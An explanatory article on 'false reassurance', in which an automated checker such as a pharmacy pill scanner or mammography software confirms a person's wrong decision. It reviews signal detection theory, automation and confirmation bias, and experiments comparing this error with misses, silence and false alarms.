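# False reassurance: when an automated system confirms a person's wrong decision

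## What false reassurance is and how it differs from a miss

False reassurance is an error in which an automated system confirms a decision that a person has already got wrong. It can happen wherever a person does some work, a machine checks it, and the person then decides whether to let the work stand. A machine that gives advice or checks work but leaves the final decision to a person is called a decision aid. Researchers have long known that a bad decision aid can lead its user into a mistake. In false reassurance, the user makes the mistake first, and the aid then removes a reason to look again. Some researchers think this is the most damaging error an aid can make. Others have evidence that aids do as much damage when they fail to flag a real problem or flag one that does not exist. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "miss", which covers several different events.

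The clearest example is a pharmacy scenario in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A pharmacist, Sarah, has a prescription for drug X but mistakenly fills the bottle with drug Z. Before the bottle leaves the counter, a camera system scans the pills to identify them. If it correctly reads them as Z, the reading doesn't match the prescription, so the system raises a flag and Sarah has a chance to fix her mistake. If it misreads them as another drug, Y, it still raises a flag, though for the wrong reason, because Y isn't on the prescription either. But if it misreads them as X, the reading matches the prescription, the light turns green, and Sarah has what looks like proof that the bottle holds X, as she believed all along.

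Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* that dispensing error rates can exceed 1% in both community pharmacies and hospitals. In *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, Lester, Li, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested a model that checks prescriptions by identifying the pills in a photograph of the filled bottle. Its precision averaged 98.5% across drugs, so when it named a drug it was nearly always right. They compared this with an earlier simulated task in which unaided people caught between 88.2% and 94.2% of the wrong bottles. A pharmacist therefore has good reason to believe a green light, which makes the occasional wrong one dangerous.

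### The two-way check

The usual way to describe the errors of a checking system is signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well an observer, human or machine, picks out a signal from background noise. For a safety check the "signal" is a problem. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, applied the framework to pills. Thirty licensed pharmacists each judged 100 bottles with the help of an AI aid that recommended accepting or rejecting each one. The signal was a bottle with the wrong drug in it, and the possible outcomes were four:

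| | Aid recommends rejecting | Aid recommends accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle holds the wrong drug | Hit (22 bottles) | Miss (2 bottles) |
| Bottle holds the right drug | False alarm (16 bottles) | Correct rejection (60 bottles) |

The name "correct rejection" is confusing here. "Rejection" refers to ruling out a problem, so in a pharmacy a correct rejection means that the aid correctly approves the bottle.

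The aid in this experiment leaned heavily towards flagging. It caught 22 of the 24 wrong bottles, at the price of flagging 16 of the 76 right ones. Designers can shift that lean by moving the threshold at which the system raises a flag, and the theory has a formula for where the threshold ought to sit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, gives it in this form:

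best threshold = (probability of no error ÷ probability of error) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The result is the threshold at which a flag is worth raising. It is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence must be if there is an error than if there is none. If 24 bottles in 100 are wrong and the stakes are equal for wrong and right bottles, the threshold is 76 ÷ 24, or about 3.2. If the stakes are twenty times as high for wrong bottles, the threshold drops to about 0.16, and the checker should flag on slight suspicion. With the same stakes but only one wrong bottle in 100, the threshold is about 5, because nearly every flag would now fall on a good bottle.

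The formula uses a single value for the harm of a miss. If false reassurance is especially harmful, one value is not enough, because the harm depends on how the miss reaches the person and whose work it concerns.

### Five patterns when the system names the item

A two-way table also assumes that the system can only flag or approve. Sarah's scanner does more than that: it names a drug, and it has many to choose from. (The model in the 2026 pharmacist study had 352 drug codes.) The abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* lists the five patterns that can then occur when the prescription is for X:

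| Drug in the bottle | Drug the system names | What the pharmacist sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Approval | Correct approval |
| X | Y | Flag | False alarm |
| Z | Z | Flag | Correct warning |
| Z | Y | Flag | Simply incorrect recognition, but a correct warning |
| Z | X | Approval | False reassurance |

The system fails in three of these five rows if it is graded on recognition, but in only two if it is graded on its warnings. The difference is the row for simply incorrect recognition, in which the system mistakes one wrong drug for another but still gives the pharmacist the warning she needs.

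If Sarah has filled the bottle correctly, any misreading causes a false alarm, because the system flags every drug other than X. But when she has filled it incorrectly, a misreading causes false reassurance only if the system reads the drug as X. The same rate of recognition errors can therefore produce many false alarms and very few false reassurances, or many of both, depending on which drugs the system confuses with which.

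The five patterns also show what some studies are comparing. Kim and colleagues tested the idea with students matching rotated shapes instead of pharmacists filling bottles. They compared false reassurance with simply incorrect recognition, which in the two-way table means comparing a miss with a hit. This fairly tests whether the content of a wrong reading matters. But we would expect people to do better after a warning, even an accidental one, than after an approval, and the comparison doesn't show whether false reassurance is worse than other misses.

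Category names can also hide the distinction. The 2026 pharmacist study sorts its trials into four groups by whether the bottle was filled correctly and whether the recognition was correct. Read literally, "wrong fill-incorrect recognition" covers both Z read as Y and Z read as X, although one would alert the pharmacist to the error and the other would confirm the wrong fill.

### Three meanings of "miss"

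False reassurance is in the same cell of the two-way table as every other miss, but these events look quite different from one another to the person who has to deal with them.

A miss can be silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while also reporting when the reading on a gauge left its safe range. Some students had an aid that alerted them with a synthesized voice when it detected a gauge failure. When the aid missed a failure, these students received no message about the gauge. They had not committed to any view about it and were busy with the joystick.

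A miss can also be an explicit approval of something that someone else chose. In the 2025 pharmacist study, if the AI missed a wrong bottle, four checkboxes on the pharmacist's screen turned green. The students at the gauge never got a visible approval like this. But the pictures in the pharmacist study came from a mail-order pharmacy where a robot fills the bottles, so the pharmacist had no earlier decision to defend.

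In Sarah's case, the system approves a choice she has already made. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly gave the human and the aid the same information. A combat identification aid, for instance, scans a scene for threats, and the soldier can look at the same scene. Sarah's scanner checks her completed work, so its errors reach her when she already has an answer. Another difference may matter just as much. If an AI wrongly approves a bottle filled by a robot, a pharmacist who had no part in filling it still checks it before it reaches the patient, whereas the only remaining check on Sarah's bottle is Sarah, who made the mistake. Kim and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and a disaster gets through when the holes line up. Sarah's lapse and the scanner's wrong approval are two such holes.

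These meanings can overlap. One version of the aid in the 2026 study appeared only when its reading conflicted with the pharmacist's decision to accept or reject. If a pharmacist accepted a wrong bottle and the AI had also classified it as a match, no alert appeared. Although someone else had filled the bottle, the decision to accept it was the pharmacist's own. The silence in effect confirmed that decision, because a user who knows how the aid works can take the absence of an alert as agreement.

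The meaning of the claim that false reassurance is "worse than a miss" therefore depends on the kind of miss. It can mean that an explicit approval does more harm than silence, or that approving a wrong answer does more harm when the person has already committed to it than when it is someone else's work. A third comparison, with having no checking system at all, gets less attention than it should. Sarah might well have dispensed Z without the scanner, so false reassurance harms her patient only to the extent that she would otherwise have caught the slip.

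Comparisons between misses and false alarms need the same care. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did, but a miss in their study meant that the system gave no alert. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) casts doubt on whether the finding extends to tasks where people can plainly see what the system got wrong.

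### Words for what the person does

Two other terms describe the person's behaviour instead of the machine's. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines an omission error as a person's failure to act because the system gave no warning, and a commission error as a person's following wrong advice from the system.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses standard cockpit examples to illustrate omission and commission errors. A pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds commits an omission error if the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. The example of a commission error is a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots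 did so. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same error.

False reassurance doesn't fit neatly into either category. Sarah acts on a wrong output, the green light, which makes her error one of commission. But her mistake is to leave a bad bottle alone, which looks more like omission. The distinction affects what studies measure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, covers only commission and leaves omission to future research. It found that people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But any experiment that measures a machine's influence by whether people change their answers will not detect false reassurance, because the person's answer already agrees with the machine's.

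Dixon and colleagues, drawing on Joachim Meyer's work, distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is none. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance, so that people go back to watching the gauge themselves and neglect their other work. Sarah complies if she re-examines the bottle after a red flag, and relies on the system if she bags the bottle after a green light. These terms don't distinguish approval from silence, because a green light and an alarm that never sounds both count as the system finding no problem.

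Two biases can explain why a person in Sarah's position dispenses the bottle. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or its silence, instead of available evidence. Writers disagree about whether contrary evidence must have been available for the term to apply. Kahn and colleagues use it for over-reliance in general and treat the disregard of contrary evidence as the severe form. Jovchevski and colleagues insist that contrary evidence must have been within reach, since otherwise the person had no way to know better. They call the bias weak when people never consult that evidence and strong when they see it and still defer to the machine. In the pharmacy, the evidence is the colour, shape and imprint of the pills. Sarah's bias is weak if she never looks at them, and strong if she notices the wrong imprint and dispenses them anyway. If her workload leaves her no reasonable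 chance to look, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes, and it occurs with or without an automated system. *What's the Difference?* (2026) applies the concept to people who ask an AI system about their symptoms, often with a guess already in mind about what is wrong.

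The two biases can be distinguished in other situations. A pharmacist checking a bottle that a robot filled has made no earlier choice to confirm, so if she trusts a wrong green light, automation bias is the better explanation. When the system flags a bottle that Sarah filled herself, confirmation bias inclines her to dismiss the flag, while automation bias inclines her to heed it. When the system approves her mistake, both biases incline her to accept the approval, so an experiment that looks only at false reassurance cannot separate their effects.

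## The case that false reassurance is the most harmful error

Kim and colleagues, who wrote Sarah's story, are the main advocates of this view. They call the error "incorrect reassurance" and write that its outcome "may be most damaging", because the wrong drug could then reach the patient. They predicted that people would make more wrong final decisions and lose more trust in the system after false reassurance than after a simply incorrect recognition.

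These predictions are narrower than the claim that false reassurance is the worst error, which would also require comparing it with false alarms and silence. Kim, Lester and Yang returned to the subject in *Beyond Binary Decisions* (2025), a *Human Factors* article on how the type of AI error affects trust and performance.

Part of the argument comes from James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes safeguards as slices whose holes open and close at random, so they line up only by chance. Suppose a pharmacist misfills one bottle in 100, the scanner wrongly approves one in 50 of those, and a last look at the pills catches half of what remains. If the three safeguards fail independently, one bottle in 10,000 goes out wrong. But the pharmacist takes the last look herself, and the scanner's approval gives her a reason to skip it. If she catches only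 one wrong bottle in ten after an approval, nearly twice as many go out. Random holes don't capture this, because the scanner's error makes the pharmacist's check more likely to fail.

False reassurance is also hard to detect because it gives nobody a reason to check, whereas a false alarm leads Sarah to look at the bottle and find the right pills. In *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors call the same event "false confirmation" and connect it to a dispute in medical ethics. (XAI is AI that explains its output.) Kempt and Nagel had proposed that an AI system could give the second opinion on a diagnosis, unless it diverged significantly from the first doctor's view. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, no colleague would review a falsely reassured doctor's diagnosis, because the AI had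 agreed with it.

### The mental rotation experiment

Kim and colleagues tested their predictions on 35 university students, who earned $10 plus a performance bonus of up to $10. In each of 60 trials, a student saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and five possible matches. One showed the same object rotated, two showed rotated mirror images of it, and two showed other objects. The student had 15 seconds to pick the match and then rated their confidence in it.

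Next, an automated system tried to recognise the object in the picture the student had picked, and displayed the result. If the result matched the original object, it suggested that the choice was right; otherwise, it suggested that the choice was wrong. The student then had ten seconds to click "I was right" or "I was wrong". Students could not pick another picture, so those who had chosen the wrong one could get the final answer right only by clicking "I was wrong". The first and final answers each earned two points if right and lost two if wrong. A feedback page then showed the correct answer, and the student rated their trust in the system.

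The researchers set the system's error rates in advance. It recognised the chosen object correctly in 70% of trials and named a wrong object in 20%. In the remaining 10% it declared the student's choice a match whether or not it was, so students who had picked wrongly got false reassurance.

These were the average results for trials that began with a wrong choice:

| | Simply incorrect recognition | False reassurance |
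|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to final answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Change in trust | −0.8 points | −7.0 points |
| Confidence in first answer | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Time to first answer | 12.5 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

Students admitted their mistake in nearly two thirds of cases after an accidental warning, but in fewer than a quarter after a wrong approval. Kim and colleagues found statistically significant differences in final answers, final response time and trust, but not in confidence or time to the first answer, both of which they measured before the system's output appeared. They conclude that false reassurance led people to make the wrong decision quickly. The timing fits later research, cited in *What's the Difference?*, in which conflicting information prolonged decisions.

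### How much of the gap comes from the approval

The gap of 38.5 percentage points in final answers is partly due to which answer the system's error supported. A student who always followed the system would have scored zero after false reassurance but 100% after a simply incorrect recognition, because in that case the misreading led to the right answer, "I was wrong".

The scores imply that students followed the system 62.7% of the time when it flagged their wrong choice and 75.8% of the time when it approved that choice. If both rates had been about 69%, the gap in correct answers would have been exactly as large. The gap therefore shows that students followed the system and that following a wrong approval is harmful. Only the smaller difference, between 62.7% and 75.8%, suggests that approval is more persuasive than a warning.

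Even that difference could reflect good sense, because an approval was stronger evidence than a flag. The system approved 80% of correct choices (the 70% of trials with a correct recognition, plus the 10% in which it approved anything) and 10% of wrong ones, so an approval was eight times as likely after a correct choice. It flagged 90% of wrong choices and 20% of correct ones, so a flag was only four and a half times as likely after a wrong choice. Students saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could have learned this.

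A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment gave a final answer without advice, so we don't know how many wrong choices the students would have stood by if the system had displayed nothing. If they would have stood by three quarters of them, the false reassurance did almost no harm and nearly the whole gap is the benefit of an accidental warning, but if the figure is only 40%, nearly the whole gap is harm done by the approval. We also can't tell from the response times whether students hurried after an approval or slowed down to work out why the system disagreed with them.

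The experiment also produced false alarms, in which a student chose correctly but the system named a different object. But Kim and colleagues report results only for the two patterns in their hypothesis. To rank the errors, we would also need to know how often a false alarm led a student to abandon a right answer.

The 24.2% average for false reassurance rests on few trials. In about six of each student's 60 trials, the system approved whatever the student had picked, and only those where the student had picked wrongly counted. A student who was wrong half the time would have had about three that counted, and four students had none. A score based on three trials can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and the students' scores had a standard deviation of 32 points. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact average is uncertain.

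The students were also about nine points more confident in their first answers on the trials where they later received false reassurance. The system can't have caused this, because its output hadn't appeared yet. The difference was most likely due to chance, given how few trials there were. But people who are more confident in an answer will probably stand by it more often and more quickly, whether or not the system confirms it, so part of the effect may come from their higher initial confidence.

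The statistics also contain two discrepancies. Kim and colleagues report a difference in trust of 8.98 points, but their averages differ by 6.2, which is the difference that fits their test result. They also say they used a repeated-measures test, which compares each person with themselves. Only 31 students encountered both errors, so such a test would have 30 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. They report 64, which is the number for two separate groups of 35 and 31 people. If we treat the scores as coming from separate groups, we can reproduce all five test results, to within rounding, from the published averages and standard deviations.

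This probably doesn't undermine the main finding, because the appropriate test compares people with themselves, which removes differences in skill between people and usually makes the test more sensitive. It could matter for the difference in confidence, though, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.074) and might have been significant with a more sensitive test.

It is hard to judge how far the result carries over to a pharmacy. According to *What's the Difference?*, confirmation bias is stronger when people are firmly committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when the source seems credible, or when they have a personal motive to reach a particular conclusion. Sarah's scanner is much more reliable than the students' system, and she has good reason to hope that she filled the bottle correctly. But she can read the imprints on the pills, so her evidence is less ambiguous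 than a rotated shape.

### Trust after the error comes to light

Kim and colleagues attribute the larger loss of trust to outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) illustrates this bias with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who have the same symptoms. A clinical system wrongly classifies both as being at very low risk of colon cancer and not needing a colonoscopy. Mark, a hypochondriac with full insurance, asks for one anyway, and his doctors find cancerous polyps and remove them in time. Brian can't afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake for both men, but we might expect Brian to lose more trust in it.

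To test this, Yang and colleagues showed 75 adults 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants then chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid out of 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

In some trials a participant first chose correctly and the aid then recommended the wrong picture. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if the participant switched to the aid's answer, but by 3.7 if the participant kept the right one. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so this is good evidence of outcome bias. Yang and colleagues find this bias disconcerting because the final outcome depends on the person as well as the aid.

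The mental rotation result is less clear evidence of the bias, because false reassurance and simply incorrect recognition differ in the advice the student received as well as in the outcome. False reassurance misled the student, while simply incorrect recognition gave a useful warning. It's reasonable to trust a system less for misleading you, so the larger drop in trust needn't be a bias. A cleaner test would compare trials in which students accepted a false reassurance with trials in which they rejected one.

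The memory experiment also provides no evidence that false reassurance reduces trust the most. When the aid confirmed a wrong answer and the participant kept it, trust fell by 4.2 points, slightly less than the 5.0-point drop when the aid led a participant to abandon a right answer. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but it makes sense that people would be more forgiving of an aid when they had already made the mistake themselves.

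People's decisions to keep or change their answers better fit the case that false reassurance is the most harmful error. Sixty-eight of the 75 participants at least once kept a wrong answer that the aid had backed, and only one ever corrected such an answer. Students in the rotation experiment rejected false reassurance about a quarter of the time, perhaps because they could rotate the shape in their heads again, whereas people trying to remember a picture had little new information to use.

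In both experiments, people learned whether they had been right before they rated their trust. Workplaces often lack this feedback. If Sarah dispenses Z after a green light, she may learn of the mistake weeks later, or never. Until then, she can't tell the wrong approval from a correct one. In the memory experiment, trust rose by an average of 1.2 points each time the participant and the aid were both right from the start. Sarah's trust would therefore probably rise after an undetected false reassurance, and she might check the next bottle less carefully. Kim and colleagues count the loss of trust as one of the harms of false reassurance, but losing trust would help Sarah because it would make her look at the pills.

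### When doctors and AI make the same mistake

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, describes an experiment closer to this situation, because the participants didn't learn the true outcomes. Eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals judged which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections. They then saw an AI system's prediction for each child and could change their diagnosis. Rosenbacke told them to assume the system was validated and met national guidelines, but its predictions were wrong for four of the ten children.

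The physicians and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis 24 times, and no physician changed it. One physician, who had treated agreement as proof, explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct." But the physicians also kept 22 of the 31 wrong diagnoses that the AI correctly disagreed with. Much of the apparent effect of false reassurance may therefore be ordinary attachment to a first answer.

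Some evidence suggests that agreement also makes people more confident. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's own flawed one, the more closely the expert's new answer aligned with the AI's. This could happen even if agreement had no influence, since an expert who ignored the AI and repeated the old estimate might also end up close to the AI's. But the experts generally became more confident when the AI matched their earlier judgment, which is harder to explain by repetition alone.

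A much larger set of diagnoses comes from an experiment in which 109 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, saw an AI system's diagnosis with an explanation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their *Reply to* Rosenbacke and two co-authors, counted what happened to each first diagnosis. With the ear infection results, the counts let us compare false reassurance with false alarms:

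| First diagnosis | AI system | Final diagnosis wrong: ear infections | Final diagnosis wrong: skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly agrees (false reassurance) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 131 of 150 (87%) |
| Wrong | Correctly disagrees | 22 of 31 (71%) | 160 of 359 (45%) |
| Right | Wrongly disagrees (false alarm) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |
| Right | Correctly agrees | 0 of 35 (0%) | 58 of 853 (7%) |

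False reassurance has the highest error rate in both experiments. But these diagnoses were wrong before the AI gave any advice, so the rate alone doesn't measure how much damage the AI did. A fairer measure is how much higher the error rate was than when the AI was right. For ear infections, false reassurance raised the error rate from 71% to 100%, an increase of 29 points, and false alarms raised it from zero to 30%. For skin lesions, the increases were 43 and 37 points. By this measure, the two errors did similar damage each time they happened.

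This comparison is rough. The ear infection numbers are small, and cases that an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too. In the melanoma experiment, some clinicians probably changed their minds only because they were looking at the same lesion again weeks later. Neither experiment had people reconsider their answers without advice, which is also the main gap in the rotation study.

False reassurance was also not clearly the most common source of error. Rosenbacke puts it at over two thirds of all errors in the ear infection experiment, but it accounted for only 24 of the 52 errors counted after the AI's first round of advice, or 46%. In the melanoma data, it accounted for 131 of 413 errors, fewer than the 160 clinicians made by sticking with a wrong diagnosis when the AI had correctly disagreed.

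The case for ranking false reassurance as the most harmful error is stronger in a pharmacy than in a diagnostic clinic. A doctor who gives in to a false alarm replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one, which can harm the patient as much as an uncorrected mistake. A pharmacist who gets a false alarm can compare the pills with the prescription, and usually loses only a little time. The false alarm would harm the patient only if she replaced the right pills with wrong ones. After false reassurance, the wrong pills are already in the bottle, and she can harm the patient just by handing it over.

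## The case that silence and false alarms do as much harm

Even if each false alarm takes only a minute of a pharmacist's time, a pharmacist who has checked 50 flagged bottles and found the right pills in all of them will probably look less carefully at the 51st, which may be the one with the wrong drug in it. One rival view is that false alarms do the most harm, because this "cry wolf" effect weakens every later warning. Another is that a system's silence can mislead people as much as its approval.

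### False alarms and the warnings that follow them

In Joachim Meyer's account, sensible users act on alerts more readily the more often alerts are right, and relax more during silence the more often silence is right. False alarms should therefore reduce only their compliance with alerts, and misses should reduce only their reliance on silence, so neither error is obviously worse.

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms weakened both. They divided 32 students among four versions of their gauge-monitoring task. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials. One of these faulty aids caught all 40 gauge failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

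| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took more than four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those whose aid was prone to misses. They still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before they answered. They were also worse than students with a perfect aid at keeping the drifting target in place, even before any alarm had sounded. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so these students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. The false alarms seem to have made them distrust the aid's silence as well.

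We estimate from the published agreement rates that students gave about 15 wrong answers in 80 trials with the aid prone to false alarms, and about nine with the aid prone to misses. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses.

This is good evidence that a system with constant false alarms is worse than one with constant misses, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence about a system that seldom fails. An aid that catches only eight of 40 failures is close to no aid, and the students treated it that way. Their sensitivity and overall response times did not differ significantly from those of the group without an aid. They knew the aid would usually stay silent during a failure, so they had good reason to watch the gauge, but Sarah has no such warning about her scanner.

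The damage may also depend on how noticeable the errors are. Dixon and colleagues point out that people can spot a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, if ever. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two errors equally noticeable in a simulated drone task, where 68 participants used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions. Trust fell by similar amounts whichever error the aid was prone to. Participants complied more with the aid prone to misses and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms, as Meyer's account predicts. False alarms may therefore do some of their extra harm because they are hard to overlook, but that harm is still real in workplaces where people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

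### When silence misleads

The case against silence starts with an experiment that, unlike the mental rotation study, included a group with no automated system. Linda Skitka, who published the study with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers said the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

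The flights contained 100 events. In six of them the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. In six other events the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The trade publication Aviation Today reports these results as error rates of about 41% after silence and 65% after a false prompt, compared with 3% without the aid.

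The students could doubt the aid and still leave the monitoring to it. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Yet those who felt that it let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11.2 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. They got 2.3 fewer right when it was silent and 3.9 fewer when it gave false instructions, assuming, as the published totals imply, that the unaided group made no errors on the six false-instruction events. Silence therefore did a little over half as much damage as false instructions, which happened equally often.

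Skitka's students followed false prompts almost twice as often as Dixon's followed false alarms, and accepted silence about eight times as often. The tasks differed, but so did the error rates. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, while Dixon's unreliable aids were wrong in 32 of 80 trials. Errors seem more likely to mislead people when they are rare, but frequent errors also slow people down when the system is right.

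A later experiment suggests that an obvious absence of advice does less damage than bad advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system with an automated aid. After several trials with perfect advice, the aid failed for the first time, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and lost a modest amount of accuracy, while those who got wrong advice lost much more.

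This result counts against the view that silence is as bad as wrong advice, but it concerns silence that people can notice. Someone who has received a diagnosis for every fault can see when one is missing. The case that silence can reassure is strongest for systems like smoke detectors, which people expect to be quiet when nothing is wrong but which are also quiet when they fail.

### Cancers without a mark

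In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas of a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. A British clinical trial found that the marks made no significant difference to readers' average performance. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how such misses affected readers.

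Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 cases with many more such failures. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked ten correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and left nine with no marks at all. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the software's output, and 19 other readers judged them without it. The readers recalled these proportions of the cancers:

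| Software's output | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 21% | 46% |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues removed six such cases from the full set, readers with CAD still recalled only 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

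The readers had reason to find the software's silence informative. It put an average of about two marks on each case, so an unmarked image stood out. In the earlier trial, a typical set of 60 cases had one or two cancers among roughly ten unmarked images. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked images showed cancer, and nobody had told the readers about the change. They may have trusted the absence of marks as much as was justified in the earlier trial.

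Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could have happened. The readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The second possibility is very close to false reassurance. Readers were told to examine the films before looking at the software's output, so a reader could already have been leaning towards "no recall" and then decided on it because there were no marks.

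The researchers added the group without CAD only after seeing the first results and could not assign readers to groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with CAD also recalled nine percentage points fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the nine points roughly measure that reluctance, the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers shrinks to 16. That is still substantial, but the data can't fully separate the effect of CAD from other differences between the two groups.

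A newer study avoids this problem by testing the same people twice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI missed. The median share of those cancers that readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

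The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that lead author Adnan Taib and his colleagues take this as a sign of reduced search effort. That is plausible, but a drop of about 6% seems small compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which would fit Alberdi's second explanation.

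On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly did not recall) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although we might expect false prompts to reduce specificity. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had put three prompts on that mammogram, with suspicion scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers despite the prompts.

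Both changes could also have happened because the readers became less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would have led them to catch fewer cancers and send fewer healthy women for tests. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone worked without AI first. However, Hall reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how the readers looked at the images, which suggests that the wrong suggestions had some effect of their own.

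### A clean image and an explicit "Normal"

The mammography readers saw no marks, but some systems explicitly label an image as normal. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested such labels on chest X-rays. Radiologists read the same 90 images on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session, but in the other three each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which an experimenter also read aloud. The researchers had made up the labels so that four cancers were labelled "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal".

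Without AI, the radiologists failed to follow up those four cancers an estimated 2.7% of the time. With the wrong "Normal" label, that rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the AI. The increase of 18 to 30 percentage points is about the same as the effect of silence in the mammography studies. This is the best support for the claim that a system's silence can mislead people as much as its approval. But the studies covered different diseases and readers, and the X-ray figures come from only five radiologists and four cancers.

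In the same experiment, false alarms changed the radiologists' decisions at least as much as wrong approvals did. Without AI, the radiologists ordered unnecessary scans for the eight healthy patients 51.4% of the time, but they did so 80.5% to 86.0% of the time when the label was "Abnormal".

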